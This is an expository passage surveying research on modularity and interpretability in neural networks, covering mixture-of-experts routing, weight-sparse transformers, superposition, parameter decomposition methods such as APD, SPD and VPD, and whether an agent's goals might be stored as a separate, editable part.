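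The ablation test gives much weaker support. In the second layer, the gap was almost the same as in the ordinary network, whose blocks of neurons had no boundary between them. A gap can arise without specialised modules, because the test assigns each class to the block that is most active for it, and disabling an active block is likely to hurt performance. Golechha's penalty gave the largest gap in that layer, though most classes there belonged to only two or three of the four modules. In the third layer, competition gave the largest gap and spread the classes evenly. The paper's introduction claims that penalising links damages accuracy, but in its results that penalty and the new method reduced accuracy by about the same amount.

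In a further control, the modules specialised without becoming independent. The network was trained with the same two extra terms, but all its modules stayed switched on. The modules came to prefer different classes, yet the network did badly when later limited to one module at a time.

### Mixture-of-experts layers

Many large language models have a similar division built in. In an ordinary transformer, every token (a word or part of a word) passes through the same large layers of neurons. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one such layer with several separate networks, called experts. A small router gives each expert a score for the current token and sends the token only to those with the highest scores. If two experts are active, the output is

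y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x)

where x is the layer's input, E₁ and E₂ are the two experts' outputs, and g₁ and g₂ are weights based on the scores. With 64 experts of equal size, only about 3% of the expert weights are then in use for any one token. This lets engineers build much larger models without a matching increase in computation, which is the main reason for the design. Training usually includes a term that keeps the experts equally busy, because otherwise a few of them may take most of the tokens.

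The design guarantees separate parts but doesn't determine what they do. Experts could divide text by subject, such as law or medicine, by type of token, such as verbs or punctuation, or in ways that no person would recognise. In the 2023 work on pretrained transformers described earlier, neurons with the same function tended to be in the same experts. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) cites research by Guo and colleagues for the claim that the active units in these models still respond to unrelated things. Both can be true, because an expert can contain more than its share of neurons for one function and still serve many others.

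Neither finding shows whether experts specialise by subject or by type of token. An expert that handles the word "plaintiff" will look like a legal expert even if it responds only to that word. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to track which expert receives a common word such as "the" in texts on different subjects. If the same expert receives it in a contract and a recipe, the router is probably responding to the token, but if the expert changes with the subject, the router is also using context.

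Routers can learn to divide inputs by content, at least for pictures. The study of competing modules also included a version in which a learned router chose the module. With four modules, the choice of module carried 36% of the maximum possible information about the picture's class, compared with 46% for competition. The two methods were about equally accurate with four modules, but with 16, accuracy was 51.0% for the router and 56.8% for competition. These networks sent each whole picture to one module, whereas a language model routes every token separately in each mixture-of-experts layer, so its experts may well divide the work differently.

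### Removing almost every weight

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, made no attempt to divide a network into groups. Working at OpenAI, they trained language models in which nearly all weights are exactly zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. (Mixture-of-experts models are sparse in a different sense, since they use few of their weights at a time but nearly all of those weights are non-zero.)

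After each training step, the researchers keep the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They start with all the weights and tighten the limit gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is non-zero. A zeroed weight can return if a later step makes it large enough. The researchers also allow only about a quarter of the activations at each point in the network to be non-zero. Most of their models had eight layers and learned to predict Python code.

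To measure how tangled a model was, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could reach a given level of performance when all other units were fixed at their average activation. They then counted the non-zero weights connecting those units. At the same level of task performance, the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many of these connecting weights as ordinary models that predicted code about equally well.

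Some of that difference probably comes from counting every nonzero weight as a connection. If ten neurons read from ten channels, an ordinary model has 100 connections between them because none of its weights is exactly zero, while a sparse model may have only ten. The search removed whole units, not single connections, so an ordinary model's circuit may include many connections that contribute almost nothing. But the sparse circuits are also small in absolute terms. The one for quotation marks has 12 units and nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head (a component that copies information from earlier tokens) carries the result to the end of the text.

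A small circuit needn't be a module. The four main components of this one have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only nine of them. Gao and colleagues also found that some units in their circuits take part in unrelated tasks, though much less than in ordinary models. Weight sparsity made it easier to isolate what the model does in one task, but it did not necessarily divide the model into separate parts.

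Setting more of a model's weights to zero, while keeping the total number of weights fixed, makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improves both. But a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built for full matrices. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models. They also had difficulty keeping circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists this as an obstacle.

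One result suggests that ordinary training may produce similar solutions without the sparse wiring. In another task, a sparse model must close a list with either one bracket or two. Its circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so the signal should be weaker in a long list. As predicted, the model failed on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is only indirect evidence that the models use the same method, since different methods can fail on the same inputs.

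Follow-up work has examined the remaining weights and tried larger models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes eight-layer models with about 416 million weights, trained to suggest steps in mathematical proofs with up to 90% of the weights set to zero. The sparsest of these models keep about 42 million weights, or one in ten, which is a far larger share than one in a thousand.

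Korznikov and colleagues restricted neurons' activity instead of their weights. They trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can respond to any one token. To test whether the neurons had recognisable roles, the researchers had another language model describe what activated each neuron, then use that description to predict which new passages would activate it. Random guesses would be correct 50% of the time.

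| Model | Neurons per layer | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Eight active neurons | 8,192 | 86.6% |
| No limit, same prediction loss | 1,024 | 60.5% |
| No limit, same number of neurons | 8,192 | 66.7% |

The model with the limit needed eight times as many neurons to predict text as well as the smaller model without one. Korznikov and colleagues also trained a smaller layer without the limit to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each neuron in the smaller layer mixed the roles of about 150 neurons from the sparse one. A shortage of neurons is therefore one reason networks share them between tasks. It can't be the only reason, because the unrestricted model with 8,192 neurons per layer had as many neurons as the sparse model, and they were still much harder to describe.

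## What modularity would give interpretability

Weight-sparse models are easier to explain than ordinary ones but need far more computation. If ordinary networks were already modular, researchers might get some of the same benefit without the extra computation. A large network is too complicated to understand all at once, but if it divides into parts that exchange little information, a researcher can study each part while ignoring what happens inside the others. If each part does one recognisable job, its description will be short, and the descriptions will combine into an account of the whole network. And if only one part does each job, the researcher knows where to check for an ability, edit it or remove it.

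Modularity could reduce the number of interactions to study. Among 100 components there are 4,950 possible pairwise interactions. If the components form ten groups of ten, there are 45 pairs inside each group, or 450 in total, plus 45 pairs of groups, which makes 495. This tenfold reduction depends on treating each group as a single unit when studying how groups interact. If three components in every group communicated with three in every other group, there would be 405 links between groups instead of 45. If all ten did, the total would be back at 4,950.

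Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that without modularity, networks "simply couldn't be decomposed into separable functional units". Their notion of modularity requires only that a network have distinct parts that do different things on different inputs. Such parts could still exchange a lot of information whenever they are in use together.

### Separate parts that are still hard to understand

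A part can be separate without doing a job that people have a word for. The clusters that Hod and colleagues found in image networks were often coherent but rarely matched the classes of picture. Even in weight-sparse language models, only 12 to 31% of the weights have a single short description, according to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. Bushnaq and colleagues had the same difficulty when they studied how a small language model closes an angle bracket. Five pieces of one weight matrix helped carry the information that a bracket was open. The researchers could describe what activated four of them, but the fifth seemed to respond to text between an opening mark and a closing mark that they couldn't identify.

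A narrow link between two parts can also carry a complicated code. Suppose one module reads two digits and passes them to another module as a single number. If the number is ten times the first digit plus the second, the link is easy to understand. But training could also assign the numbers from 0 to 99 to the hundred pairs of digits in an arbitrary order. The modules would still have only one connection, and a graph measure would give them the same score. But a researcher would need a table with a hundred entries to interpret the number.

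Backup copies make an ability harder to remove. If two parts can each do the same job, disabling either one does little damage, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that neither matters. Researchers can detect this redundancy by disabling the parts both separately and together. Bushnaq and colleagues did this with the two pieces of the model that contributed most directly to closing the angle bracket.

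| Disabled | Probability of the closing bracket | Fall in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.547 | |
| First piece | 0.158 | 6.4 times |
| Second piece | 0.243 | 3.8 times |
| Both | 0.046 | 25 times |

If the pieces contributed independently, disabling both should divide the odds by about 6.4 × 3.8, or 24, which is almost exactly what happened. Neither piece is a backup for the other. But this is only one pair, and the researchers picked it for its large effect, which would tend to rule out backups because a backup has little effect while the original is working. In the same model, they also found two interactions whose roles in recognising phrases such as "it is" mostly overlapped.

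### Goals as a separate part

In 2022 the AI Safety Camp team suggested that an agent's goals might be one of its modules. People seem to keep their goals somewhat separate from their picture of the world and their plans, at least when they reason abstractly, and the team asked whether the same is often true of other agents. If it isn't, the team hoped to learn which pressures produce modules and use those pressures to make agents develop their goals as separate parts, which would be easier to modify and control.

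Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of ten numbered rooms and always ends up in room 3. One design stores the number 3 and the rule "move towards the stored room". Another stores a separate instruction for each room: go right in rooms 1 and 2, stay in room 3, and go left in the other seven. The two robots behave identically. An engineer can send the first robot to room 8 instead by changing one number, but in the second robot no single part represents its goal, and the engineer has to change six of the ten instructions.

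Good behaviour therefore doesn't show that an agent stores its goal separately. Wentworth suspected that large evolved agents do, but he had no proof. Nayebi's results concern what an agent has to remember, not what it aims for. Han and colleagues found a separation between kinds of reasoning, which makes some division between broad functions plausible. But a goal could influence every kind of reasoning, so their result is little evidence about whether goals are stored separately.

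A direct test would replace the part suspected of holding the agent's goal and check whether the agent then pursued a different goal just as competently. Disabling the part wouldn't be enough, because damage to the agent's planning or its picture of the world would also stop it from reaching its goal. None of the modularity experiments described so far includes this replacement test.

### More features than neurons

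Most searches for modules divide neurons into groups, which assumes that different jobs use different neurons. Superposition threatens this assumption. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* illustrates it with a small network that Elhage and colleagues designed in 2022. Five features have to pass through two hidden units, and the network has to reproduce them at its outputs:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

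Here x is the list of five feature values and W is a table of weights with two rows and five columns. Each feature has one column, which we can draw as an arrow on a plane. If the features are rarely active together, training often arranges the arrows as a regular polygon, here a pentagon.

Suppose each arrow has length 1 and every output has a bias of −0.31. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the weighted total is 1 for its own output, 0.31 for the two neighbouring features and −0.81 for the other two. After the bias and the ReLU, the first output is 0.69 and the rest are 0, so the network identifies the right feature but underestimates its value. If features 1 and 3 are both active with a value of 1, their own totals are only 0.19, which the bias and the ReLU reduce to 0, while output 2 is 0.31 even though feature 2 is absent. Because of these errors, sharing neurons works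 only if such combinations are rare.

Two neurons can form at most two groups, so the five features can't each have their own group. Each neuron helps represent at least four of the features, so disabling either one would disturb all of those. The hidden layer is also a very narrow link between the inputs and the outputs, yet neither of its two activations means much without the other.

Superposition doesn't rule out larger modules, because one group of neurons could carry hundreds of features for language while another carried hundreds for arithmetic. But the pentagon suggests that a network short of neurons might save space by mixing the jobs a researcher would most like to separate. The features that interfere badly with each other should be ones that seldom occur together, and features from unrelated jobs are good candidates.

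### Looking for parts in the weights

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* proposes dividing a network's weights instead of its neurons. Its method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), treats all the weights as one long list of numbers, θ, and writes this list as a sum of components of the same length:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

In the rotating network, each hidden unit mixes both inputs, so no grouping of the hidden units can separate the two jobs cleanly, but two components can. One contains the weights that lead from x₁ through the hidden units to y₁, the other contains the weights that lead from x₂ to y₂, and together they make up the whole network. When x₂ is zero, we can delete the second component without changing the outputs. Even a stored fact such as "the sky is blue" could be one component, even if it involved neurons in many layers.

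There are endless ways to write a list of numbers as a sum, and APD looks for one with three properties:

- The components should be faithful, which means that they add up to the original weights. APD penalises the squared difference.
- As few of them as possible should be necessary for any one input. APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component influences the output, runs the network with only the most influential ones, and penalises any change in the output.
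- Each should be simple. APD penalises components that use more layers than necessary, or whose matrices read from and write to more directions than necessary.

The researchers tested APD on networks whose mechanisms they already knew. In the network with five features and two hidden units, the components pointed in almost exactly the same directions as the true columns of W (a cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 means the same direction) but were about 11% too short. APD needed a special adjustment for this network, and it worked more reliably on a version with 40 features and ten hidden units.

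Another network had to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, each function of the form x + ReLU(x) for a different input. APD found a component for each function. When the researchers disabled half of the components but kept the one for the active input, the output barely changed. Disabling the active input's component changed the output much more. Some components also computed part of a second function. This happened more often when the 50 neurons were spread over two layers, although the components still largely matched the right functions.

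APD is impractical for large networks because each component is as big as the network itself. It also works only within a narrow range of settings, including the number of components an input should need, which researchers usually don't know in advance. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) addressed these problems in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* by dividing each weight matrix into much simpler pieces called subcomponents. Each subcomponent reads a single number from its input and writes that number along a single direction. The researchers group subcomponents into full components afterwards.

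Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) also replaces the gradient estimates. For every input, a small trained network predicts each subcomponent's importance, g, between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)·r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can end up anywhere between on and off. Training penalises both importance and changes in the network's output, so a subcomponent should get a low importance only if removing any amount of it is harmless.

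SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's test networks and in two harder ones where APD struggled. Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted SPD to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy model that continues repeated sequences, and found subcomponents in GPT-2 small that correspond to concepts such as golf and basketball.

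### A whole language model

The 2026 paper by Bushnaq and colleagues applies a stricter version of this method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to an entire language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The earlier method relied on removing supposedly unimportant subcomponents at random. VPD also searches for the combination of them whose removal changes the output most, and trains the decomposition to withstand that removal.

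The stricter test is meant to rule out decompositions that match the network's outputs without reflecting how it works. For example, a decomposition could have one component for each training example that does nothing but produce the right output for that example. It would pass a test that switches off all the other components. If some of the others can stay on, however, they interfere with the output, and the decomposition fails. The same requirement allows explanations to be combined. If one set of subcomponents accounts for one input and a second set accounts for another, a model that contains both sets should still handle both inputs.

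The researchers divided the model's 24 weight matrices, not counting the tables that convert tokens to and from activations, into 38,912 subcomponents. Storing these takes fewer than 150 million numbers, whereas the same number of APD components would take about 1.1 trillion. About 10,000 of the subcomponents were in use, and on average 205 of them mattered for any one token. Considering only those 205 reduces the possible pairwise interactions from about 50 million to about 21,000.

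The explanations are incomplete, though. When the researchers kept only the subcomponents that mattered for each token, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. The decomposition was fairly robust when the search for harmful removals ran for 20 steps, but a 160-step search found combinations of removals that changed the predictions drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how robust the decomposition must be for explanations of single inputs to combine into an account of the whole model.

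The bracket example shows how much the standard matters. A circuit of 14 subcomponents predicted the closing bracket correctly when all the other subcomponents were switched off, but it failed completely when the search could choose which of them to leave on. For a closely related prediction, the circuit found under the stricter test had 162 subcomponents.

The parts that VPD found often spanned several of the model's built-in parts, such as attention heads. Researchers usually study attention one head at a time, and one head in this model attended mostly to the previous token. But when Bushnaq and colleagues removed the interaction between two subcomponents, attention to recent tokens collapsed in every head where it had been moderate or strong.

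They also edited the model by changing the output of one of six subcomponents that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". The edit was meant to make the model predict "o", the mouth of a surprised face, and it worked, with some side effects. For comparison, they trained a small addition to the same matrix to do the same thing. When trained on 947 examples, the addition did better than the manual edit. With only ten, it had fewer side effects near the emoticon but more in the rest of the text. Bushnaq and colleagues call the task cherry-picked. It also doesn't test removal. A strong new signal from one subcomponent can override the other five, but deleting the ability would require dealing with all six.

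VPD may hide backup copies altogether. If either of two subcomponents is enough for a job, the network works as long as one of them stays on. The penalty on importance then favours marking only one as important, which makes the other look unused.

Parts that are always in use are hard to separate for a different reason, which is that the method relies on finding inputs that need one part and not the other. A comment on the LessWrong post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* acknowledges that VPD would have trouble telling apart many circuits in the same layer if every token used all of them. This could matter in the search for goals, since a goal that affects everything an agent does might always be active.

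The 67-million-parameter model appears to be the largest language model that anyone had decomposed as a whole by September 2026. A post narrated on LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) describes the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Weights Read and Write Features*. They applied VPD to a single matrix in Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. They then gave another language model four examples that activated one subcomponent and one that didn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It succeeded 20% of the time, no better than guessing.

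Cao and colleagues' method scored 62% on the same matrix, and they also used it on one matrix in Qwen-3-8B, which has about eight billion parameters. Their method learns from the matrix's output, while VPD learns from the model's final output, many layers later. Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement that unneeded components be removable in any combination, because including it had mixed or negative effects. Their components are easier to interpret than VPD's in these models, but may not be separable, and the argument from modularity needs parts that are both interpretable and separable.

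### Explanations without modules

Researchers have explained many things about networks without first dividing the networks into modules. Hod and colleagues cite work from 2020 in which Cammarata and colleagues examined an image network by hand and found that neurons for the parts of a car feed into a detector for the whole car.

In language models, the most popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, which learns a large set of directions in activation space and describes each activation as a sum of a few of them. These directions, usually called features, often correspond to recognisable things. The method was built to cope with superposition, so it can learn many more features than there are neurons. Researchers then connect the features into circuits. Cao and colleagues, who want to combine this approach with the study of weights, say it has revealed interpretable features and made it possible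 to compare different versions of a model. Bushnaq and colleagues criticise such methods but also say they have led to significant advances in understanding what networks represent.

In 2022, Wang and colleagues described a circuit that completes sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a book to". Some attention heads detect that Ben's name occurs twice, others use this to suppress attention to it, and a third group copies the remaining name, Anna. Cao and colleagues' method later identified weight components for these steps without using the circuit in training. These components added detail to an explanation that already existed.

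Those who study weights reply that activations are only the results of a computation. Goodfire, the company where most of the core VPD team work, argues that a real explanation also has to cover the computation that produced them. Another weakness of features is that the number a researcher finds depends on how many the method is allowed to learn. In Bushnaq and colleagues' comparison, related methods that learn features found more of them roughly in proportion to this limit, often by splitting a broad feature into narrower ones. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents even when the researchers made eight times as many available. VPD also had a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active parts at first, but that lead disappeared when all the methods had the same training objective.

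For many purposes, a good circuit may be enough. To explain why a model completes a sentence with "Anna", a researcher only needs to find the parts that matter for that sentence, whether or not they also do other jobs. Modularity would matter more to someone trying to show that a network does not have a certain ability or goal. Explaining a thousand behaviours can't rule out another one that nobody thought to test, but a complete list of parts, each with a known job, might. Nobody has such a list even for the 67-million-parameter model, in which Bushnaq and colleagues have studied only a handful of behaviours.
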